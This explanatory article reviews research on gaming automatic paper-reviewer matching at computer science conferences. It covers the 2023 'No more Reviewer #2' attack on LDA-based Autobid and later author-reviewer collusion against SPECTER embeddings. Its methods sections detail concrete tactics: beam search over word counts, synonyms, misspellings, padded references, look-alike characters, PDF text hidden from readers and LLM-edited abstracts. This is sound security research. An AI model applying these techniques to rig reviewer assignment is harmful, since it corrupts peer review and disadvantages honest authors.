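# Manipulating automatic reviewer assignment: the "No more Reviewer #2" study and later evidence

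## How conferences match papers to reviewers by machine

Computer science researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. Conferences choose which papers to accept by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission, score it and recommend for or against it. Traditionally, the program chair, the researcher who runs the selection, assigned submissions to reviewers by hand. Large conferences now leave most of this work to software that compares the text of each submission with papers the possible reviewers have written.

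Authors thus supply some of the information the software uses to choose their reviewers. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) showed in simulations that authors can exploit this by altering a manuscript so that the software assigns reviewers they want or drops reviewers they fear. (The title refers to an academic joke that the second reviewer is always the hostile one.) Thorsten Eisenhofer, Erwin Quiring and Doreen Riepel were then at Ruhr University Bochum, and Quiring was also at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Thorsten Holz was at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, and Jonas Möller and Konrad Rieck were at Technische Universität Berlin. CASA, Bochum's research cluster for computer security, the German research ministry and the European Research Council each funded part of the work. Eisenhofer presented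 the paper on 11 August 2023 at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main conferences in computer security, according to *Adversarial Papers* (2023), a news item from BIFOLD, Rieck's institute in Berlin.

### Why conferences automate the job

Conferences match papers to reviewers by machine because of the volume of submissions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, counted 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had received 6,538 submissions three years earlier. The main track alone offered more than 400 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer, too many for any chair to look through.

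Other conferences have grown similarly. AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about double the 2025 figure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that its committee had over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's number. Many of the initial submissions were abstracts that never became papers. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the program chairs, reports nearly 26,000 submitted papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), reported 19,525 valid submissions and 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting. For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author and set a tighter limit for newcomers, saying that a fast-growing field may not have enough experts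 to read everything.

A paper's chances depend a good deal on which reviewers it gets. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In each experiment, only about half of the papers that one committee accepted also got past the other, as *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) recounts. Some of that disagreement is noise that no author can influence, but having a sympathetic reviewer instead of a sceptical one could easily decide whether a paper near the acceptance line is accepted.

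### From a PDF file to a list of reviewers

The pipeline that Eisenhofer and colleagues examined first extracts the text from the submitted file, usually a PDF, with a standard tool called pdftotext. It then converts the text to lower case and reduces words to their stems, so that "attacker" and "attackable" both become "attack". Next, it removes stop words such as "the" and "of". The result is a list of counts, $x$, with one entry for every stem in the vocabulary. This list doesn't record word order or what the paper argues, so a paper that proves a theorem and a paper that refutes it could have nearly the same $x$.

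A vocabulary contains many thousands of stems, too many for a useful comparison, so the software next compresses $x$ into a few topics. It uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical topic model that describes a text as a mixture of topics inferred from its words.

LDA uses a deliberately artificial model of how documents are written. It assumes a fixed set of topics, each a probability distribution over the vocabulary. One topic might give high probability to "cipher", "key" and "proof", another to "malware" and "binary". Each document has its own mixture of topics, with most of the weight on a few of them. Each word is produced by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring, from the words in a large collection of papers, the topics and mixtures that plausibly produced them. Nobody labels the topics or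 specifies them in advance. The exact calculation is intractable, so implementations approximate it.

Once fitted, the model works as a function $\Gamma$ that turns a list of word counts into a topic mixture $\Gamma(x)$. The conference applies the same function to its reviewers. Each reviewer $r$ has a reviewer archive $A_r$, the set of past papers that the system takes as evidence of expertise, and the software pools the words of those papers and computes $\Gamma(A_r)$. The matching score is the dot product of the two mixtures:

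$$b_{r,x} = \Gamma(A_r)\cdot\Gamma(x)$$

That is, the formula multiplies the two shares for each topic and adds up the results. The 2023 paper calls this number a "bidding score". This name can be confusing because a bid is usually a reviewer's own statement of interest in a submission, which the formula doesn't use.

The scores don't yet settle who reviews what, since every paper needs several reviewers and no reviewer can take them all. Let $y_{r,x}$ be 1 if reviewer $r$ gets paper $x$ and 0 if not. The software looks for the assignment with the highest total score:

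$$\text{maximise } \sum_r \sum_x b_{r,x}\, y_{r,x} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r y_{r,x} \le L_x \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \sum_x y_{r,x} \le L_r \ \text{ for every } r$$

Here $L_x$ is the number of reviewers a paper should get and $L_r$ is the most papers a reviewer will take. Standard linear programming methods solve this problem efficiently. For its 2025 conference, AAAI solved nearly the same problem as the system in the 2023 study, according to Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*.

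### An example with two topics

Suppose there are only two topics, cryptography and malware, and each paper gets two of three reviewers. A submission starts out as 70% cryptography and 30% malware. Its author then rewrites it until the model infers 40% cryptography and 60% malware.

| Reviewer | Archive $\Gamma(A_r)$ | Score, submission at (0.7, 0.3) | Score, submission at (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
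| R1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| R2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R3 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.56 |

R1's first score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The original version goes to R1 and R2, and the rewritten version goes to R3 and R2. Rewriting the paper therefore replaces R1, the cryptographer, with R3, even though the research may not have changed.

The author changed the submission more than necessary, since a cryptography share just under one half would have been enough. If $a$ is that share, R1 scores $0.2 + 0.6a$ and R3 scores $0.8 - 0.6a$, and the two lines cross at $a = 0.5$. R2 scores 0.50 whatever the share and comes second on either side of that point, so an author who fears R2 can't avoid them by changing the balance of these two topics. Real systems have many more topics, which give an author more ways to change the scores, but they also have many more reviewers with overlapping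 interests. Eisenhofer and colleagues stress that an edit which raises one reviewer's score tends to raise the scores of everyone with a similar archive.

The dot product also favours specialists, so the highest score doesn't always go to the reviewer whose mixture is closest to the submission's. A submission at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.56 with R1 but would score only 0.52 with a reviewer whose archive was also at (0.6, 0.4).

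A paper's assignment also depends on the other submissions. Suppose a second submission is at (0.9, 0.1), which gives it scores of 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26 with R1, R2 and R3, and R1 will take only one paper while the others will take two. Giving R1 to the second submission yields a total of 2.12, and giving R1 to the first yields 1.88. The original version of our first paper therefore gets R2 and R3, despite its score of 0.62 with R1. An author who manipulates the scores can strongly influence the outcome but not fully control it, because they don't know what else people have submitted.

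### Toronto, Autobid and the move to embeddings

The best-known system of this kind is the Toronto Paper Matching System, which Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel described in 2013. Microsoft's conference software included it, and NeurIPS, ICML and the security conference ACM CCS used it. In 2023 Eisenhofer and colleagues called it the de facto standard. Its code is not public, so they worked with Autobid, an open-source program that closely follows the Toronto design and that supported reviewer assignment at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) in 2017 and 2018. Results on Autobid are only indirect evidence about the Toronto system, though the two share LDA and the same general pipeline.

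Machine-learning conferences have since largely moved to a different kind of text comparison. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, describe SPECTER, a neural network that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have used and that was a default model on OpenReview, the platform many of these conferences use for reviewing. SPECTER turns a paper into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. Its developers used citations to train it to place a paper near the papers it cites. The conferences give it only titles and abstracts, so an author trying to influence it has a couple of hundred words to work with, rather than the whole paper and bibliography available with Autobid.

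Autobid pools a reviewer's papers before it compares anything. With SPECTER, the software compares the submission $p$ with each paper $q$ in the archive separately, by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $v_p$ and $v_q$, and then combines the results. It can take the average or the maximum:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(p,r) = \frac{1}{|A_r|}\sum_{q\in A_r}\cos(v_p, v_q), \qquad s_{\text{max}}(p,r) = \max_{q\in A_r}\cos(v_p, v_q)$$

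Choosing between the average and the maximum can change which reviewer ranks higher. If one reviewer's three papers have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to a submission, and another's all have 0.7, the average favours the second reviewer (0.7 against 0.6) and the maximum favours the first (0.9 against 0.7). Hsieh and colleagues report that conferences generally prefer the maximum because it has seemed more accurate. But under the maximum, a single paper can put a reviewer near the top of the list for a submission outside their specialty. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this weakness with a language-model specialist who once co-authored a paper on graph learning.

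Conferences seldom match on text alone. Many let reviewers look through titles and abstracts and bid on papers. According to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), ICLR also takes recommendations from area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of submissions. Bids can strongly affect the match. For AAAI-26, Cui and colleagues raised the text score, a number between 0 and 1, to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". This raised an eager reviewer's text score of 0.5 to 0.84, ahead of a better-matched colleague at 0.8 who had entered no bid. An unwilling reviewer's 0.5 fell to about one millionth. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on.

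### What was known before 2023

Bids carry a lot of weight, and some people have abused them. In a 2021 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring, a group of authors and reviewers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Program chairs at an unnamed large AI conference had uncovered it. Members told one another the titles of their submissions, although reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. They hid their conflicts of interest, bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, and wrote glowing reviews. Some sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring. Littman relied on the chairs' unpublished investigation and withheld identifying details, so outsiders can't check the case, and one case isn't enough to estimate how common such rings are.

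Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, tested dishonest bids on a realistic assignment system and found it very vulnerable. Most later countermeasures also dealt with bids, and some venues, including the computer-vision conference CVPR, dropped bidding altogether. Hsieh and colleagues point out that dropping bidding works only if the remaining text comparison is hard to game.

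A PDF file can show one text to a person and give another to software, for instance through doctored fonts. In 2017 Ian Markwood and colleagues used this trick to mislead automatic reviewer assignment, and Tran and Jaiswal followed with similar attacks in 2019. Both teams tested their attacks on latent semantic indexing, an older technique that Eisenhofer and colleagues say real systems such as the Toronto one do not use. An author caught with a doctored file also has no innocent explanation, whereas a few extra references or an odd synonym are much easier to explain away. Neither team had tried to steer the assignment by changing the words that reviewers see.

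## How the attack alters a paper

Eisenhofer and colleagues consider an attack by an author who works alone and changes only the submission. It involves no dishonest bids and leaves the reviewers' archives as they are. Hsieh and colleagues later studied an author who colludes with a reviewer. The reviewer also prunes their own archive to suit the paper, so the pair can manipulate more than a lone author can.

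The 2023 study considers attackers with two levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the assignment system, including the trained topic model and the reviewer archives, and so can calculate every matching score before submitting. Few real authors could do this, but the white-box case shows how strong the attack can get. A black-box attacker knows only the general design of the system and public facts about the conference, especially who is on the program committee that reviews the papers. Hsieh and colleagues object that assuming the attacker knows the committee doesn't fit machine-learning conferences, where an author can often look up last year's reviewers but not this year's.

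### The goal and the limits

The author draws up two lists: $R_{\text{sel}}$, the reviewers they want, and $R_{\text{rej}}$, the reviewers they want to avoid. If $R_{x'}$ is the set of reviewers that the system assigns to the altered paper, the attack succeeds when

$$R_{\text{sel}} \subseteq R_{x'} \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{rej}} \cap R_{x'} = \emptyset$$

Either list can be empty. The author can't ask for more reviewers than a paper gets, or reject so many that too few remain. To keep the problem manageable, the study assumes that the reviewers with the highest scores get the paper, regardless of limits on their workloads and competition from other submissions.

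Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the word counts, so that $x' = x + \delta$. Two limits apply to it:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \le L_1^{\max}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le L_\infty^{\max}$$

One limit caps the total number of words added and removed, and a second caps the change in how often any one word appears. An author who adds "malware" 30 times and removes "cipher" 20 times has changed 50 words in total and no single word's count by more than 30. Without the second limit, the search could repeat one useful word so often that a reader would notice. The altered paper must also make sense and look like an ordinary submission.

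### Why the ranking is hard to change

Because the scores of similar reviewers rise and fall together, the author has to work on the gap between them. For two reviewers $r$ and $s$, it is

$$b_{r,x} - b_{s,x} = \big(\Gamma(A_r) - \Gamma(A_s)\big)\cdot\Gamma(x)$$

so only the topics on which their archives differ can change their order. If the two archives have nearly the same mixture, the bracket is close to zero and no amount of rewriting will separate the two reviewers by much.

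Many attacks on machine-learning systems use gradients. They calculate how a tiny change to each input would alter the output, then move the inputs in the most useful direction. This is hard to do with LDA, because word counts are whole numbers and the software works out the topic mixture by a long approximation. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, did use a gradient-based descent method against LDA, to find the best way to tamper with the texts from which a model learns its topics. Someone submitting a paper can't use that approach, because the model has already learned its topics.

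Each word also has little effect on a paper's topic mixture, which summarises thousands of words. An author usually has to change many words to shift the mixture, whereas changing a few can be enough to fool a neural network that classifies texts.

The attack also faces a theoretical obstacle. In *EvaLDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler task, in which an attacker replaces a limited share of a document's words with similar ones to raise or lower a single topic as far as possible. They concluded that finding the best replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof seems to have a gap, because it lets the effect of the replacements be any function of the chosen words without constructing an LDA model that behaves that way. Even a correct proof would give conferences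 little protection, since it would concern the best possible edit in the worst case, and an author only needs an edit that works. Zhou and colleagues found a usable approximation by treating the effect of each replacement as independent of the others. On NeurIPS papers, it moved a target topic from tenth place to about seventh on average by replacing 1% of the words.

### Comparing unfinished versions

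Eisenhofer's team also settles for a search that finds good edits without guaranteeing the best. The search compares unfinished versions of the paper by their loss, a number that falls as a version gets closer to the goal. For the reviewers the author wants, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{sel}} = \sum_{r \in R_{\text{sel}}} \text{rank}_x^{r}\,(1 - b_{r,x})$$

where rank 1 is the top of the list. Suppose the author wants a reviewer who is in eighth place with a score of 0.30. The loss is 8 × 0.70 = 5.6. An edit that lifts the reviewer to fifth place and a score of 0.40 cuts it to 5 × 0.60 = 3.0. If the same edit had lifted the rivals just as much, the reviewer would still be eighth and the loss would be 4.8. Multiplying by the rank therefore favours edits that move the reviewer past other people over edits that raise everyone's score.

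For the reviewers the author wants to avoid, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rej}} = \sum_{r \in R_{\text{rej}}} \max\big(\text{rank}^{\text{rej}} - \text{rank}_x^{r},\, 0\big)\,\big(b_{r,x} - b_{\text{rej},x}\big)$$

Here $\text{rank}^{\text{rej}}$ is a target rank safely below the cut-off for assignment, and $b_{\text{rej},x}$ is the score of the reviewer at that rank. The first factor is the number of places the reviewer still has to fall, and the second is the score they still have to lose. If the target rank is 10 and the tenth reviewer has a score of 0.35, a reviewer in third place with a score of 0.50 contributes 7 × 0.15 = 1.05. Once the reviewer drops to tenth place or lower, they contribute nothing.

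The search adds the two losses together, so a single run can try to replace one reviewer with another. Once a version meets the goal, the search minimizes $-\gamma$ instead, which widens the margin $\gamma$ between the listed reviewers and the cut-off. A wider margin helps if the real scores differ slightly from the predicted ones, or if another submission competes for the same reviewer.

### Choosing words

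To find useful words, the search estimates how characteristic each word $w$ is of each reviewer $r$:

$$Q_r(w) \propto \sum_t P(w \mid t)\,P(t \mid r)$$

For each topic $t$, this multiplies the word's share of the topic by the topic's share of the reviewer's archive. In the earlier example, reviewer R1's archive is 80% cryptography and 20% malware. If "cipher" makes up 5% of the cryptography topic and 0.1% of the malware topic, the sum for R1 is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0402. For R3, with the opposite mixture, it is 0.0108. The search keeps only the few thousand most characteristic words for each reviewer.

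Adding R1's most characteristic words would also make other cryptographers more likely to be assigned the paper, so the search compares R1's list with those of close rivals. Suppose R1's list is "cipher", "key" and "lattice", one rival's is "cipher", "key" and "signature", and another's is "cipher", "signature" and "protocol". The search adds "lattice", which is only on R1's list, and removes "signature", which is on both rivals' lists but not on R1's. It leaves "cipher" alone because changing it would affect all three. When the author wants to avoid R1, the search does the reverse.

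The rivals are reviewers near the target in the current ranking. The search draws many random groups of them. For each group, it makes two new versions of the word counts, one with a batch of words added and one with a batch removed.

Eisenhofer and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several candidate versions of the paper at each step. A search that kept only the best version could get stuck where every single edit increases the loss, even though two or three edits together would reduce it. In each round, beam search generates new versions from every candidate, calculates their losses and keeps a small fixed number for the next round. The choice is partly random and favors versions with a lower loss, so a weaker version may still be kept and lead to a better one after more edits. The search stops when a version meets the goal by a wide enough margin or after a fixed number of rounds.

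### Three classes of change

The result is a list of instructions, such as "add 'lattice' 12 times and remove 'signature' five times", which the author then has to carry out in the paper itself. Eisenhofer and colleagues built six kinds of change for this and grouped them into three classes, ordered by how easily an author could deny wrongdoing.

| Class | Change | Adds words | Removes words |
|---|---|---|---|
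| Text-level | Extra references | Yes | No |
| Text-level | Synonyms | Yes | Yes |
| Text-level | Misspellings | No | Yes |
| Text-level | Generated sentences | Yes | No |
| Encoding-level | Look-alike characters | No | Yes |
| Format-level | Text that only software reads | Yes | Yes |

Text-level changes alter the paper's visible wording. To add references, the program searches a database of real publications for those whose bibliography entries contain the most words the attack needs. It can also insert up to three extra words into an entry, which is riskier because anyone who looks up the cited work can see that the entry is wrong.

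Synonyms can both add and remove words. The program takes them from a word embedding trained on 11,770 security papers, so that they suit the field. It accepts only synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word. A misspelling removes a word because the software no longer recognises it. The program first tries common misspellings, such as "appearence", and swaps or drops letters only if it can't find one.

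The team generated sentences with a small version of the language model OPT, further trained on the same security papers. The program gives the model the end of the related-work or discussion section and has it continue the text using some of the wanted words. The team admitted that the results weren't always plausible and assumed that a real attacker would polish them by hand. It also expected better language models to make this easier, and models have improved greatly since 2023.

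Encoding-level changes leave the page looking the same but alter the characters behind it. If an author replaces a letter in "signature" with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, people still read the same word, but the software treats it as an unfamiliar string and doesn't count it. Format-level changes use an older trick, giving the software a different text from the one on the page. They can add or remove almost any number of words without a visible trace. An author can't plausibly deny either kind of change once somebody finds it.

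How the software prepares the text makes these changes easier. It counts stems, so the author can lower a stem's count by editing any word that contains it. It also skips stop words, so the author can give up a "the" or an "of" without affecting any count.

### Going back and forth between counts and text

Few of these changes match the search result exactly. Suppose the result is to add "malware" once more, and the author cites a paper called "Detecting Android Malware with Graph Networks". The entry also adds "detect", "android", "graph" and "network", along with the cited authors' names and the conference name. The altered paper therefore has a different topic mixture from the one the search predicted, and perhaps a different ranking.

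*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms, with malicious Android apps as its main case. Software converts an object, such as an app or a paper, into numbers, and an attacker can work out which numbers would give the desired result. But there may be no way to turn those numbers back into a working object. A list of word counts, for example, may not match any sensible paper. Changes that keep the object valid also introduce what the study calls side-effect features, and an attacker usually can't calculate their influence in advance.

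Eisenhofer and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the word counts and the document:

1. The program extracts the word counts from the current paper.
2. The search looks for changes to those counts that would produce the wanted ranking.
3. The program carries out as many of these changes as it can in the document.
4. It extracts the counts again from the altered paper, side effects included, and recalculates the ranking.
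5. If the paper still misses the goal, the search starts again from these new counts.

Some edits turn out to be impossible, for instance because a word occurs only in a part of the document where the program's methods don't work. The program records these words and excludes them from later rounds, so the team doesn't have to write special rules for every kind of layout.

Side effects can also help the author. A citation added to supply one word may also contain the name of a wanted reviewer's co-author, or a title close to that reviewer's interests, and so move the reviewer further up the ranking. Eisenhofer and colleagues present this as a correction to Pierazzi and colleagues, although the earlier paper had already allowed for both helpful and harmful side effects.

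### When the author can't see the system

The attack requires matching scores, which a black-box attacker can't get from the conference. The attacker can instead look up the program committee, collect its members' papers and train a surrogate for the conference's model on them. But LDA gives different results each time it is trained, even on the same data.

Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016), in *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, ran LDA twice on the same texts, changing only their order. For 25 of the 40 topics, the overlap in leading words was 55% or less. Some topics are more stable than others. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, trained 20 models on about 271,000 notes by programmers on changes to the Firefox browser. A topic about undoing earlier changes kept the same five leading words in the same order in every run,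 while a vague one built around words such as "update" and "add" varied from run to run.

If a second run divides the vocabulary into topics differently, every reviewer's topic mixture changes, and an edit that succeeds against one model may fail against the next. Listing the same topics in a different order has no effect, because the matching score sums over all topics.

In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) trained LDA repeatedly on artificial texts generated from known topics. The models' topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. If the same holds for real papers, a surrogate will share some of the conference model's errors. That would help an attacker, who needs to predict the conference model rather than recover the true topics.

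Eisenhofer and colleagues have the black-box attacker train several surrogates on the same collected papers and attack them all at once. The search generates candidate edits for each surrogate separately, pools them, and ranks each candidate by the sum of its losses across all the surrogates. With three surrogates, an edit with losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.1 beats one with losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 8.0, even though the second edit does better on two of the three. The search continues until every surrogate assigns the paper the wanted reviewers, which makes success against the unseen system more likely. However, each extra surrogate requires more changes to the paper. An author who only wants somewhat better odds can use a single surrogate and alter far fewer words.

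## What the simulated attacks achieved

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their attack on a simulated version of the 2022 IEEE S&P conference. They ran Autobid with the conference's real committee of 165 people and gave each paper to the five reviewers with the highest matching scores. They had no access to the submissions, so they used 32 accepted papers whose LaTeX source files were public. They ignored conflicts of interest in the main tests.

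For each reviewer, the team collected up to 40 recent papers, mostly through Google Scholar, then drew 20 at random as the archive and kept the rest for the black-box tests. It trained the topic model eight times, because LDA gives a different model on each run, and averaged the results.

The attacker never had to move a reviewer far. To test selection, the team took reviewers ranked sixth to tenth for a paper and tried to get them into the top five. To test rejection, it tried to push a reviewer out of the top five, and to test substitution it did both at once. It ran 100 random combinations of papers and reviewers for each goal. The team chose highly ranked reviewers because a paper on binary analysis would raise suspicion if it went to a cryptographer. That is sensible for an attacker, but we can infer little from the results about how hard it would be to bring in a reviewer from 50th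 place.

### With full access to the system

A white-box attacker who used format-level changes reached the goal in 99.7% of cases, and the median attack took about seven minutes to compute. The team did not limit how many words could be changed in this test. They also compared the attack with two simpler methods. Hill climbing adds words from the topics associated with the wanted reviewer, without checking which rival reviewers share them. Morphing copies words from papers for which the wanted reviewer already ranks high.

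| Goal | Median words changed | Most changes to any one word | Hill climbing, median words | Morphing, median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select a reviewer | 704 | 17 | 1,652 | 3,059 |
| Reject a reviewer | 1,032 | 43 | 2,255 | not reported |
| Swap one for another | 2,059 | 62 | 5,526 | not reported |

The unaltered papers averaged 7,649 words, so selecting a reviewer meant changing about 9% of the text, rejecting one about 13% and swapping two about 27%. Individual cases ranged from 9 words to 22,621, almost three times the length of an average paper. Rejecting a reviewer took more changes than selecting one because a reviewer in the top five already shares many topics with the paper and with the other reviewers near the top.

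Hill climbing succeeded in 92.2% of cases and morphing in 91.1%. These crude methods therefore usually work if the attacker can hide any number of words in the file, though the team's search needs far fewer.

The results were similar on another committee. For the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium, with 120 reviewers and 24 papers, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and changed a median of 1,033 words across the three goals, compared with 1,115 for IEEE S&P. The team also drew random committees of 100 to 500 people from a larger pool. The success rate stayed between 98% and 99%, and the number of changes stayed about the same.

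Choosing more of the panel was much harder. The attack placed two wanted reviewers in 99% of cases, with a median of 1,136 changed words, and four in 92% of cases, with a median of 3,145. Choosing all five worked in only 65% of cases and took a median of 5,968 words, equal to 78% of an average paper. When the attacker also tried to push two named reviewers well down the ranking, success fell to 50% and the median rose to 8,510 words, more than an average paper contains.

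### With visible wording alone

Thousands of changes to a paper's visible text would ruin it, so the team ran a separate test that limited each kind of visible change. The basic limits allowed up to 25 genuine extra references, five references with inserted words, 25 synonyms, 20 misspellings, and generated sentences containing about ten of the words the attacker wanted to add. Format-level changes were not limited because readers can't see them.

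With text-level changes alone, the white-box attack succeeded in 40.75% of cases. Quadrupling the budget raised this to 67.13%, but a paper could then have 100 extra references and 80 misspellings. In one run, which Eisenhofer and colleagues published with their code, a quarter of the basic budget was enough for 22% of the targets. That budget allows about six genuine references, six synonyms, five misspellings and a few other changes. At the basic budget in the same run, look-alike characters raised success only from 40% to 45%, while adding format-level changes raised it to 100%.

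The 40.75% figure covers only fairly easy targets. The team drew them from cases that needed at most 1,000 word changes, which excluded more than half of the rejections and more than half of the swaps, based on the medians in the table. The success rate for visible wording would almost certainly be lower across all the original targets.

The attack also worked better when the program went back and forth between the word counts and the document. Even with format-level changes, it succeeded in only 77% of cases if the program altered the document once without returning to the search. With more rounds, success reached 100%. Large budgets could make the attack slightly less reliable, because the program made bigger changes in each round and caused more side effects.

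### Without access to the system

In the black-box tests, attacks succeeded more often when they used more surrogate models, up to 90% of the time for selecting a reviewer and 81% for rejecting one.

The attacks using surrogates needed many more changes than the white-box attacks. With one surrogate, the median was 1,990 words, well above the white-box figure, presumably in part because the team had the search aim for a wider margin. With eight surrogates, it was 7,556, nearly the length of an average paper. These tests used format-level changes, and an edit of that size would be hopeless in visible text. The study therefore shows that an attacker with full access can succeed by changing visible wording, and that an attacker without it can succeed by using hidden text. It doesn't show how often an author would succeed in the most realistic case, with neither full access nor hidden text.

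To test how well the attack transfers between models, the team altered 100 papers using eight surrogates and submitted each paper to eight separately trained assignment systems. 96% of the papers got the wanted reviewer on at least four systems, and 34% did on all eight. A real conference would probably run only one of these models, so an author wouldn't need to succeed on all eight. Some of the successes weren't due to the attack, because a reviewer's rank varies from model to model and some systems already assigned the wanted reviewer to the unaltered paper.

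The attack worked even when the surrogate models were trained on different papers from the conference's system. It succeeded 78.0% of the time when the papers were identical, 80.0% when 70% of them overlapped, 79.6% when 30% did and 82.8% when none did. The team attributes this to LDA's instability: two models trained on the same papers differed about as much as two trained on different ones. An edit that works on several surrogates already has to tolerate such differences. But even with no overlap, the surrogates were trained on other papers by the same reviewers, so this result doesn't show that the attack works for an author who doesn't know the committee.

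### Competing submissions

The team ran another simulation of reviewer selection to test the effect of competition for reviewers, with 200 to 1,000 competing submissions, five reviewers per paper and at most ten papers per reviewer. This time the software solved the full assignment problem. The team reports that the attack remained effective, though its success rate fell slightly as submissions increased. It plots the success rates on a scale from 40% to 90%, which suggests they were clearly below the 99.7% in the main test.

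The team's solution is to search for a wider margin. An author whose paper is rejected can also try again at another conference. Conflicts of interest are less of an obstacle because a wanted reviewer who ranked first still ranks first when other reviewers are excluded.

### An author and a reviewer against SPECTER

Hsieh and colleagues, who presented their study at USENIX Security in August 2025, tested their collusion attack on SPECTER. They used 3,218 accepted papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023.

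The colluding reviewer removes every paper from their archive except the one most similar to the submission. The author then edits the abstract, usually with the help of a language model, in two ways:

- **Adding themes.** The author adds background about the reviewer's topic. In one example, a paper on combining text and image models gained a sentence about robots that search for objects. Together with the trimmed archive, this took the reviewer from 101st place to first.
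- **Adding keywords.** A program tries each word from the reviewer's remaining paper at the end of the abstract and keeps those that raise the similarity most. The author works up to ten of them into the text. They needn't keep their technical meaning. "Manifold", a geometric term in the reviewer's paper, could go into the abstract in the sense of "a great deal".

SPECTER is public, so the colluding author and reviewer can compute the similarity of any draft exactly. They can test the draft on last year's reviewers if they don't know this year's. Hsieh and colleagues developed the attack on 2022 data and found that an edited paper's 2022 ranking for the colluding reviewer predicted its 2023 ranking well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.93. The attack therefore doesn't require knowing the current committee, as the black-box attack on LDA does.

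Most of the tests started with a reviewer in 101st place. OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for anyone below 100th, so such a reviewer would be very unlikely to get the paper honestly. In 25 attacks where a person checked and revised the edits, the reviewer reached the top five 92% of the time and first place 76% of the time. Fully automatic attacks, which added only one sentence about the reviewer's work, did about as well:

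| Starting rank | Attacks | Reached first place | Reached top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 300 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 100 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 100 | 48% | 67% |

Success fell slowly as reviewers started further down the ranking, probably because scores in the middle are so close together. Only a few reviewers are exceptionally similar to a given paper, and below them a small gain in similarity can move a reviewer past hundreds of others. The starting score also mattered. Among reviewers ranked 101st, those with unusually high similarity for that rank reached the top five 99% of the time, compared with 82% for those with unusually low similarity.

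In their instructions for repeating the experiments, Hsieh and colleagues estimate that 40 automatic attacks cost $5 to $10 in language-model fees and take about three hours on an ordinary processor.

### How much the colluding reviewer adds

Trimming the archive without changing the abstract moved reviewers from 101st place to the top five in 41% of cases. This works when the software averages the similarity scores of a reviewer's papers, because the reviewer can delete the papers that lower the average. It can't help when the software uses only the best-matching paper's score, because deleting the other papers doesn't change that score.

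Hsieh and colleagues also tested editing only the abstract, without changing the reviewer's archive. Reviewers then reached the top five in 32% of cases when similarities were averaged and 49% when the maximum was used. They conclude that the maximum is more vulnerable, which holds if reviewers can't trim their archives. If they can, the average looks worse, because the 93% success rate comes from a simulation that averaged the other reviewers' similarities. For conferences that use the maximum, as most prefer to, 49% is probably a better indication of the risk than 93%.

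The attack was much weaker when reviewers had to keep more papers in their archives. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a summary by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah for the 2025 Peer Review Congress, reports that only 19% of attacks reached the top five when the archive held ten papers. The 32% above is higher, probably because that sample included reviewers with fewer than ten papers, whose averages are easier to shift.

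### Is neural matching easier to steer?

Eisenhofer and colleagues consider LDA relatively robust compared with neural networks. The SPECTER results seem to support them. Hsieh and colleagues contrast their own success rate of about 92% with the less than 70% that the earlier attack achieved without PDF tricks. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Attack on Autobid (LDA) | Attack on SPECTER |
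|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Author alone | Author and reviewer |
| Text the software compares | Whole paper | Title and abstract |
| Papers and reviewers | 32 and 165 | 3,218 and 7,900 |
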